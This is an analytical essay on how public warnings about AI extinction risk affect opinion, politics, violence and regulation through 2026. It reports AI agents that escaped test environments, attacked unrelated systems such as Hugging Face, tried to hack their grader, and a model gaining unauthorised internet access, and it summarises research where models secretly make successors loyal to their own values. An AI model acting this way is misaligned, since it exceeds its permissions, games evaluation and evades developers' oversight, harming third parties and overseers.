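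One explanation, from *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), is that people avoid reminders of their own death, misjudge exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their lives. The paper therefore recommends talking about concrete harms. This may well attract more supporters, but they may ask for action on those harms rather than on catastrophic risk. In 2024 California's Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes within weeks of vetoing one on catastrophic risk. A campaigner who mainly fears extinction might do better with a few supporters who want a law to prevent it than with many who want laws on other harms.

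Warnings about present harms and future catastrophes may work together. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August 2026 in which liberals and conservatives reacted to messages about AI risk. One sequence worked with both liberal and conservative men and women. It began with jobs, data centers and harm to children, moved on to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophes. However, focus groups are small, and approving of a message is much easier than acting on it.

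Research on *fear appeals*, messages that try to change behavior by frightening people, suggests another reason why warnings about extinction move so few people. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined studies of 248 samples with about 27,000 participants in total. Frightening messages had an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations, which means that a typical person who got one scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group on whatever the message was meant to change. The effect was about twice as large when the message also told people that they could do something about the danger and that it would help. The researchers found no conditions in which fear appeals backfired.

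Most of those studies were about health, where a person can act on a warning alone, such as by getting a test. Nobody can personally make AI safe, and one voter's letter to a senator changes little. The finding still gives campaigners a reason to pair each warning with a specific request, such as a law requiring outside tests. It also weakens the claim that frightening people is counterproductive in itself. However, Bostrom and Belrose feared a backlash from governments and companies, which experiments on individuals can't detect.

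### Who gives the warning

The leaders of AI companies now give the most prominent warnings about AI, but 74% of Americans have little or no trust in them, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June survey of 1,690 adults, found that only 9.1% thought the industry proposes rules mainly to protect the public.

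Yet many people believe these leaders when they say AI could kill everyone. In a mid-September 2026 poll of 2,064 adults commissioned by *Politico*, about half thought such warnings were sincere, while 26% thought they were marketing (*Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, The Express Tribune, 2026). A company is more believable when it calls its own product dangerous than when it calls it safe, because the admission could cost it money. Anyone trying to reduce public alarm therefore can't expect much from reassurance by AI companies. About three quarters of the audience distrusts them, and reassurance would serve their interests.

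### False alarms in the weather and in AI

Weather forecasters have some of the best evidence on the false-alarm effect, because they issue thousands of warnings and soon learn which were right. About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that expected tornado deaths were 12% to 29% higher in areas where the false-alarm rate had been one standard deviation higher.

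Other studies found that false alarms had little or no effect. For *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. A county's actual false-alarm rate didn't predict whether residents took shelter, and residents' estimates of that rate didn't correlate with the actual one. For *Crying Wolf* (1998), Dow and Cutter studied South Carolinians whom officials had told to evacuate for two hurricanes in 1996. Both hurricanes hit North Carolina instead, and the first false alarm had little influence on whether people left for the second. Deaths are better evidence than what people report about themselves, so the effect is probably real for tornadoes but far from universal.

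False reassurance can also reduce public trust. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger et al., 2015) found that people who thought their tornado warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, whether the errors they perceived were false alarms or missed tornadoes. An official who tells the public that AI is under control risks the second kind of error, failing to warn of a real danger.

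A tornado warning expires within an hour or so, and sometimes the tornado comes, which restores people's trust. The extinction warnings of 2023 had no expiry date, and nobody would be left to learn from a correct one, so people can only judge these warnings while they haven't come true.

How much a quiet period should lower trust in a forecaster depends on what the forecaster predicted. Suppose a listener thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be reliable or useless, and that a reliable forecaster's warnings come true half the time while a useless one's never do. After ten misses in a row, the chance that the forecaster is reliable falls from 50% to 0.1%. Now suppose the warning is that AI has a 2% chance each year of destroying humanity. Even if that is correct, ten quiet years are 82% likely, so they should lower the listener's confidence in the warning only from 50% to 45%. But many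 people who hear "extinction" don't take it to mean "2% a year", which supports the advice from 2023 to be candid about timing.

Polls on AI also show something like a temporary false-alarm effect. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) found 46% of Americans concerned that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In a survey of 1,110 adults reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, the share was down to 36% by late 2024. Kevin Roose thought people were starting to discount the predictions by then, but less news coverage could also explain the drop. Concern was high again by September 2026, so two quiet years hadn't led the public to ignore warnings.

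The skeptic who predicted in 2023 that everyday use would reassure people was partly right. Gallup (2026) reported that attitudes toward AI improved for two years, then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults. But using AI doesn't reliably reassure people. In an earlier YouGov survey, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them.

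### What the polls asked

Pollsters have asked about AI in so many ways that a question's wording can matter more than its date. Besides the surveys above, the table draws on YouGov (November 2023), Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and the AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults described in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

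| When | Source | What people were judging | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | YouGov | Concern that AI will end the human race | 46% concerned |
| November 2023 | YouGov | The same | 43% concerned |
| Late 2024 | MarketingProfs | Nearly the same | 36% concerned |
| September 2026 | The Express Tribune, on *Politico*'s poll | The risk that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity | 63% say at least moderate |
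| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% concerned |
| February 2026 | Pew Research Center | The pace of AI | 63% say too quick |
| September 2026 | Labow, on AP-NORC's poll | The pace of AI in the US | 64% say too quick |

"Could potentially threaten" is much easier to agree with than "will end", so the first five rows are not evidence of a rise from 46% to 73%.

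The last two rows are more comparable, and they hardly differ, although the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slowdown between the two polls. The comparison is still imperfect because 16% of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure. Without them, Pew's figure would be 75%. Quinnipiac also found that 53% of people in September expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which was little changed from March, so most of the public's unease came before that autumn's warnings.

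Support for stopping AI depends even more on which alternatives a poll offers. In a survey published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause, just under two-thirds of Americans backed an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. *Politico*'s poll offered a choice between a pause and continued development for the sake of AI's benefits, and 48% chose the pause while 31% chose to continue. When Quinnipiac also offered the option of slowing down, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% preferred slowing. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly reports in its headline that Americans want to slow AI, not stop it.

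In *The AI Safety Majority*, the advocacy group AI Policy Institute found the same pattern with data centers. Support for banning a local data center was 57% when the alternative was one with no AI-specific rules, but 38% when the alternative was one with mandatory safeguards. Most people choose an option between a ban and no rules when they are offered one, so there is little sign so far of the overshoot that Bostrom feared.

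### Whether opinion is dividing as it did on climate

Climate change is the standard example of an expert warning that split the public by party. In 1997 Gallup found that 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans thought global warming had already begun to have effects. By 2008 the figures were 76% and 42% (Dunlap and McCright, *A Widening Gap*, 2008). Experts became more certain over the same period. The United Nations' climate panel cautiously concluded in 1995 that humans were influencing the climate, and by 2007 it put the chance that people had caused most of the recent warming above 90%.

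For a few years, AI seemed to be avoiding partisan division. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compared surveys from 2022 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release. Democratic officials favored regulation more strongly, but support among Republican officials was growing. Clearer Thinking, which runs psychological studies, found no significant link between people's politics and their overall concern about AI. As late as June 2026, the AI Policy Institute called partisan differences negligible.

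By then a political gap had begun to appear in some polls. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares results from 2023 and 2026. Two other 2026 YouGov surveys, one from around June 1 and *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* from September, break down related questions by party.

| Poll | Belief | Democrats, liberals or Harris voters | Republicans, conservatives or Trump voters | Gap |
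|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 42% | 45% | −3 |
| YouGov, 2026 | The same | 61% | 44% | 17 |
| YouGov, around June 1, 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| Labow, September 2026 | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| The Express Tribune, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk to humanity | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| YouGov, September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |

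The political divide over AI looks like the early divide over climate. On climate, most of the new gap came from Democrats becoming more worried, while Republicans changed by only six points. On AI, liberals moved 19 points in three years and conservatives moved one. The gap over the pace of AI also seems to have widened during the summer of 2026, though the two polls came from different organizations. By the end of that summer, Trump was publicly dismissing the danger.

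Most Republicans still think AI is moving too fast, and most Trump voters see at least a moderate risk to humanity. According to Labow, similar shares of both parties say keeping AI under human control should be a high priority. The parties disagree more about how serious the danger is.

The climate record suggests that politicians affect public concern more than scientists do. *Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, 2012) combined 74 surveys from 2002 to 2010 and compared changes in public concern with possible causes. The actions of political leaders and the state of the economy had the largest effects, while efforts to spread scientific information had very little. People who want less public alarm about AI blame publicity for the split between the parties. But if AI is similar to climate, quieter experts would not have prevented that split once a president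 took a side. Their warnings may have given the president something to take a side on, but so did the economic stakes.

### Worry and votes

Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten adults told AP-NORC it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But respondents could call everything important without giving anything up, and most also gave high ratings to protecting workers, growing the economy and limiting environmental harm. Broad public support also doesn't always lead to legislation. After the Sandy Hook school shooting, about nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers, but a 2013 bill to expand them failed in the Senate.

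AI seems less urgent to people when they compare it with other dangers. When YouGov asked about nine possible causes of human extinction, 44% of respondents thought AI was at least somewhat likely to be one, compared with 70% for nuclear weapons and 62% for an act of God. AI ranked just above a worldwide inability to have children. When Quinnipiac asked about two dangers from AI, 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using it to do harm, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own.

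Few polls measure how many people would change their vote over AI, which is what a politician needs to know. Even a few such voters can decide a close election. In a hypothetical electorate of 100 evenly divided voters, 64 might say AI is moving too fast while only three would switch candidates over it. If two of the three switch to the candidate who promises limits on AI and one switches away, that candidate wins 51 to 49.

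Neither major US party is currently an obvious choice for such voters. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. AI may be becoming a voting issue faster in Britain, where *UK Compass*, a survey of 2,774 adults, found that views on AI increasingly shape how people vote. Those views cover copyright, child safety and health records as well as catastrophe, so they don't all reflect alarm.

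Voters' priorities can also change suddenly. In a discussion of a voter poll by the magazine The Argument, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to make voters care about AI. Another speaker recalled that polls had shown opposition to ending the constitutional right to abortion, but not how badly ending it would hurt Republicans. Waiting for a crisis to make voters care about AI is safe only if people survive the first one.

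### Warnings as training data

Warnings could also affect AI directly, through the text that language models are trained on. This text includes essays, novels and research papers about AI that deceives people and seizes power. If a model learns from them how an AI is expected to behave, warnings could help produce the behavior they describe. Someone who wants less public alarm could cite this as another reason not to publicize warnings.

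Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training small models from scratch on about 550 billion *tokens*, or pieces of words. They trained one model on ordinary web text and filtered out most text about AI for another. For two more, they added artificial documents, about 1% of the training text, which showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other. They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the model's own values instead of the developers'.

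| Training text | Bad choices on topics the added documents covered | Bad choices on other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly influenced the models, but these figures are weak evidence against warnings in particular. The filter removed general discussion of AI as well as stories about evil machines, so it is unclear how much of the drop from 45% to 31% came from removing warnings. The extra documents about bad AI raised the rate by only six points, and they didn't raise it at all on topics they didn't cover. A model choosing at random would score 50%, so 45% and 51% may partly reflect models with no firm tendency either way.

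Developers then train a model further to make it a helpful and harmless assistant. After this step, the model trained on the most text about bad AI made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early training on examples of bad behavior may make that behavior easier to train away. The benefit of good examples also lasted. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

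These models were far smaller than current commercial ones, and the researchers could afford to train each version only once. The models were also tested on choosing between two written options, which is very different from acting over days with real tools. A larger model might pick up more from what it reads, or more training might erase the effect.

If the effect does hold in larger models, the remedy is different training data. A developer can add examples of AI behaving well without anyone else's cooperation, whereas public silence about AI risk would not remove what people have already written, including a century of robot stories. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding such examples only in the last tenth of the initial training, which lowered scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points. Adding them also worked better than removing text about AI.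 Many of the examples describe an AI that considers doing something harmful and decides against it, so whoever writes them must first spell out the danger. Tice and colleagues do see a case for filtering out some specialized material, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which might help a model tell when someone is watching.

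## 2026: a new wave of public alarm and what followed

The events of 2026 provide some evidence about how warnings affect the rare person who might turn violent and the handful of officials and executives who decide how fast AI develops. Experiments on a few thousand people can't show these effects, though their results are easier to interpret.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on April 10, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco and set an outer gate on fire. Less than an hour later, a man hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told guards he had come "to burn it down and kill anyone inside". According to court papers described in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026), the suspect was carrying a document about AI and "our impending extinction". Nobody was hurt.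 The suspect, a 20-year-old from Texas, pleaded not guilty to charges including attempted murder.

Within days people argued over whether warnings of extinction had encouraged the attack. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, told "doomers" to look hard at "what they have helped incite", as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reported. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, blamed the doomers' dark view of humanity, and NonZero Newsletter quoted him saying such ideas "do have consequences". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter against AI alarm, thought apocalyptic talk could radicalize young, anxious people even if nobody called for violence.

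There is some evidence for this view. Goldman (2026) reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that the suspect had posted 34 messages on the public forum of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause. In one, from December 2025, he wrote that it was "time to actually act". PauseAI said that he had no role in the group and that none of the messages explicitly called for violence. He asked on the forum of another group, Stop AI, whether speaking about violence would get him banned. The group told him it would, and he stopped posting there.

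If prosecutors are right about the document, fear of extinction shaped how the suspect explained himself, but that doesn't prove he would have been peaceful without that fear. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that new details about his mental health emerged at a hearing in July. A troubled person might have found a different cause.

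Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* points out that decades of climate activism, much of it about human survival, have not led to the violence against oil executives that one would expect if such messages reliably radicalized people. The comparison is reassuring but imperfect, because climate campaigners rarely say that a few named people may kill everyone within several years.

Even a tiny effect on violence could matter. If a warning reaches 100 million people and moves one in 50 million to violence, it produces two attackers, even though nearly everyone reacts peacefully. No experiment of ordinary size could detect an effect that small.

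Much of the hostility came from grievances that had nothing to do with extinction, so keeping the public calm about extinction would not have removed them. A few days before the attack on Altman's house, someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis city council member who supported a new data center, and left a note reading "No data centers". A Princeton group that tracks political violence counted at least six cases in a year of local officials being threatened or harassed over AI policy or data centers. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) describes a man who allegedly threatened the children of Anthropic employees over a supposed theft.

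Transformer called the attack a possible result of raising the alarm before building a broad movement that could turn people's anger into political action. Valerie Sizemore, a Stop AI leader, similarly told Goldman that peaceful organizing gives people "something other than violence to do". This fits research on fear appeals, which work better when they tell people what they can do. But the suspect had already found two peaceful groups, and neither was enough for him.

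The attack made some people in the industry want a calmer debate. Altman wrote that fear about AI was justified but asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Lehane thought AI companies needed to do a much better job of talking about their technology (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better’*). Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* criticized the industry for telling everybody else to calm down after its own executives had told Congress how frightening AI was.

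Tech Policy Press' *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* recommended that AI leaders be open about the risks while avoiding doomerism. A speaker can do both by giving probabilities and saying what would lower them. But someone who believes AI has a one in four chance of killing everyone will sound apocalyptic however calmly they say it, and softening the number would understate the risk as they see it.

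### The September warnings

Five months later, people inside the companies were again warning about the risk. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in a post on X and called for a pause in AI development. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all". Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that a senior colleague publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the company, also gave a public estimate of the risk that AI would cause human extinction. That made it harder to dismiss Coxon as one disillusioned employee.

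On September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. One of the two reasons he gave for changing his mind about slowing down was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors.

The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked the agents to attack those targets, which were unrelated to their task. They also tried to hack the program that was grading them, and some sacrificed themselves so the group could succeed. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

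Anthropic committed to the first step of his plan, letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The second step was for AI companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Governments would help, because some agreements between competitors raise legal problems. The third step was for democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

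Altman replied within hours in a post that Reece (2026) quoted in *Pacing the frontier*, agreeing that companies "need to pace the frontier". Musk wrote "Dario is right". Agreement among the heads of three rival companies could have mattered a great deal, because in the race model of Armstrong and his colleagues, a leader can take more care if the teams behind it are careful too. But Musk promised nothing, and Altman promised only to give outside evaluators the same access at OpenAI.

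### Calls for less alarm

The day before Amodei's essay came out, Semafor's technology editor, Albergotti (2026), argued in his column *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* that people who blindly believe warnings of extinction will miss real risks, such as economic and social upheaval as AI changes how people work and communicate. Shoker made the same complaint about distraction, but Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did little to support it.

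The administration objected that the danger was invented. Trump first rejected pacing during a trip to Ireland, saying it would give China an advantage. On September 14 he called the idea a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to the timeline in Grech's *Dario Is Right* (2026). Vance also opposed slowing down. The conservative Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026) suggested that Amodei must be "the most annoying CEO in the country".

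Like Huang, they were not asking for calm as a way to make AI safer.

Some critics distrusted the warnings for nearly the opposite reason. The political scientist Dave Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition made AI more dangerous, and he wanted regulation. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down and was about to sell shares to the public. He thought the industry should not be allowed to police itself, even if Amodei was sincere. Someone who accepts this can still want the public to be alarmed, as long as governments decide how to respond, rather than the companies giving the warnings.

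### Are the warnings a corporate plot?

Three suspicions about the companies' motives circulated that autumn. Talk of doom might be advertising, since it implies that AI is powerful enough to do office work. It might distract people from harms such as plagiarism and water use. Or it might lead to *regulatory capture*, in which a few large companies shape the rules so that only they can build advanced AI. In an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, Garance Burke noted that the warnings came shortly before the midterm elections and planned stock market listings.

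Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, called all three theories clearly false and gave three reasons.

The first was that experts with no stake in the big companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control at 10% or more. Bengio had no major AI company to promote, and Hinton left Google to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, and Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried.

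Alexander's second reason was that the company leaders were worried before they had companies. In a 2013 debate with Yudkowsky and others, Amodei discussed the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. He didn't work in technology at the time. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he hoped companies could cooperate on safety before competition pushed it aside.

The third was that such a plot would be very stupid. It is hard to think of another industry that promotes its product by saying it might kill the customers, and a company that calls its own technology dangerous gives regulators a reason to investigate it.

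This is strong evidence that many of the warnings are sincere, but weaker evidence that the companies don't benefit from them. People who feared AI founded these companies, so it isn't surprising that their leaders held the belief early, and a sincere person can still prefer rules that suit their own business. Investors also don't seem to have minded the warnings much. On November 30, when Amodei proposed legal limits on the pace of AI, Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently didn't see the proposal as a disaster for the company.

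The rules a company asks for are a better test of capture than its motives. A company seeking protection would want federal law to override stricter state laws and shield it from lawsuits. In his second essay, Amodei instead wrote that federal safety law should be a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect companies from liability (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Large companies can still afford evaluators and audits more easily than small ones, so it matters how big a developer has to be before the rules apply.

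### OpenAI's pause and the White House accord

From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company explained that a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without a live internet connection, and has a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

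The pause lasted less than two weeks, but it is evidence that a company in a close race can stop. It also shows that a short stop by one company has little effect on the race, since OpenAI released a new flagship model in November.

On September 29, while the pause was still in force, Trump met the heads of the leading companies at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that it covered internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

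This is the closest any government has come to the low-alarm strategy, because it combined fast progress and public optimism with some safety work. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who attended, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. The safety work is the weak part because the accord creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). A company that breaks its promise risks mainly embarrassment, which is a weaker penalty when the public is calm. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

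The accord also left out other countries. A few days later Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), although the two governments had agreed at his summit with President Xi Jinping to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline might stop an accident from turning into a military crisis, but it would not slow AI development in either country.

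### Inquiries, ballots and bills

In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, confirmed it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could be expensive and could force it to change how it designs its models.

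The FTC was using its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices. That power makes it harder to rely on companies to keep the public calm, because a company that tells customers its product is safe when its own tests suggest otherwise may be deceiving them. Saying nothing is legally safer than giving false reassurance, but it can still carry legal risk.

On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures about data centers, by CNBC's count. They sided against data centers in nearly all of them. Capital B, a news organization that covers Black communities, reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers* that the industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents talked about electricity bills, water and air pollution, so the votes show that data centers are unpopular but provide very little evidence of alarm about an AI catastrophe. They could still slow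 AI if enough places refuse new data centers.

By December 4, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, which Transformer described in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Beyond that, they differ in scope.

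| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Requires government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm others, and lets the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

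None of the three is law. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, so if the president signed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. The botnet Amodei worried about could come between March and September 2027. A legislature that waits for alarm before it acts may pass good rules too late, which is a reason to prepare them while people are still calm.

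These proposals are much stronger than SB 53, California's disclosure law, but none looks like the crude permanent ban that Bostrom feared. The MONITOR Act comes closest to what Belrose feared, which was that safety researchers would have to wait for official permission. But it would require approval to release a model rather than to train one, so it would restrict a company's own research less than a training license would.

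### How slow is slow enough?

On November 30, Amodei (2026) published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing that federal law require risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a broader system for controlling the pace of progress. He still considered a full pause impossible and undesirable, partly because of AI's benefits and the danger of letting authoritarian states build it first.

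The speed limit would require a company that trains a model that advances the frontier to wait before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days for the law, while Anthropic adopted 14 days as an experiment (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

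Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered this severely inadequate. He had earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour, and Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow down to 50. After reading the second essay, he changed the proposed speed to 85, whereas in his view the driver needs to stop.

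The length of the wait matters. Häggström supposed, for the sake of argument, that self-improving AI would need six more generations of Anthropic's models to reach the dangerous level. If each generation took three months without the wait, AI would reach that level in 18 months.

| Wait after each model | Total added by six waits | Time to the dangerous level |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 18 months |
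| 14 days | 84 days | About 21 months |
| 60 days | 360 days | About 30 months |
| 90 days | 540 days | About 36 months |

The longest wait would double the time available, while Anthropic's own wait would add less than a sixth. These figures are upper limits, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait. The results would also depend on whether rivals waited.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project welcomed the essay but thought the risk could become very small only after many years of slowdown. The United States' lead over China is nowhere near that long, so in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argued that American companies should pause as soon as possible to show China they are serious, and that the two countries should then negotiate. If negotiation failed and China was determined to race, he would resume development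 as slowly as possible without losing.

Mowshowitz had a different complaint, about the "race to the top", in which Anthropic stays near the front so that others copy its safety practices. Amodei admitted that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replied that this is a bad trade if even the best labs' practices are still far from good enough.

OpenAI made its own proposal the same day. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing they have adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

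Such a limit needs a measure that every company accepts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each actual next word a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20, and a better model that gives each one a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10. Companies already calculate perplexity during training, and models with lower perplexity have generally been more capable.

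Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work together on the problem, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. A limit on perplexity would also push companies toward more *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success. This training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

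If Kaplan is right, a limit on perplexity could make companies look slower without making AI less dangerous. His offer to share figures may be more useful than the measure, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model a slower pace was harder to maintain when capabilities were hidden.

### Predictions against events

People on both sides of the dispute had predicted what public alarm would lead to. The table compares their main predictions with the record up to December 5, 2026. "Seen" means that the predicted event happened, whether or not alarm caused it.

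| Who expected it | Prediction | Result so far | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-alarm side | Bad rules | Not seen | Congress has passed none of the three proposals, and the White House accord is voluntary |
| Low-alarm side | Party division | Seen | Liberals have become much more worried than conservatives, and the president calls the danger a hoax |
| Low-alarm side | Violence | Seen | The attack on Altman's home, along with threats against AI companies |
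| Low-alarm side | A faster race | Too early to tell | Trump rejected safety work with China, but the two countries agreed on a hotline |
| Low-alarm side | Discredited warners | Too early to tell | About half of Americans thought the September warnings were sincere, and the dangers they described still lie ahead |
| High-alarm side | Binding rules | Not seen | There is no new federal law on frontier AI |
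| High-alarm side | Slower development | Not seen | OpenAI and Anthropic accepted short delays, but progress at the frontier sped up |

The low-alarm side has done better in this comparison, but partly because its predictions were easier to fulfill. A single attack can confirm a prediction of violence, while a binding law has to get through both houses of Congress and past the president. Campaigners for a pause can also point out that their best outcomes take longer. The three proposals are at most a few months old, and in California the alarm of 2023 led to SB 53 only after two years and a veto.

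The two kinds of result can also differ in how much they affect the chance of an AI catastrophe, so counting the rows doesn't show which side is right about safety. The attack could have killed several people, but it probably had little effect on that chance. A law that doubled the time available for safety work might reduce it considerably.

The false-alarm effect should become easier to measure in 2027, because Amodei's botnet warning, unlike the 2023 extinction statement, included a date. If no AI can build a botnet on that scale by September 2027, some people will say he was wrong. He could answer that companies used the time to add guardrails, and outsiders may be unable to tell which explanation is right.

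### Why the dates prove little

Much of what followed the September warnings had begun earlier, so comparing the weeks before and after them is not a reliable way to judge their effect.

| What happened after the warnings | What had already happened |
|---|---|
| OpenAI paused work on its most capable models | On August 18 it had announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning |
| The FTC confirmed its inquiry | It had opened the inquiry in the summer |
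| The White House arranged an accord on audits and controls | In May, it was considering a group to oversee testing before release |
| Voters rejected data centers | By late August the backlash was already worrying Altman |

*The New York Times* reported the White House plan for testing, and *White House working group on AI* (Hardin, 2026) gives the Future of Life Institute's reaction. The institute credited Mythos, a powerful model from Anthropic, with alerting people to what AI could do. *Data Center Backlash Has Officially Rattled Sam Altman* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the mood about data centers two weeks before Amodei's first essay.

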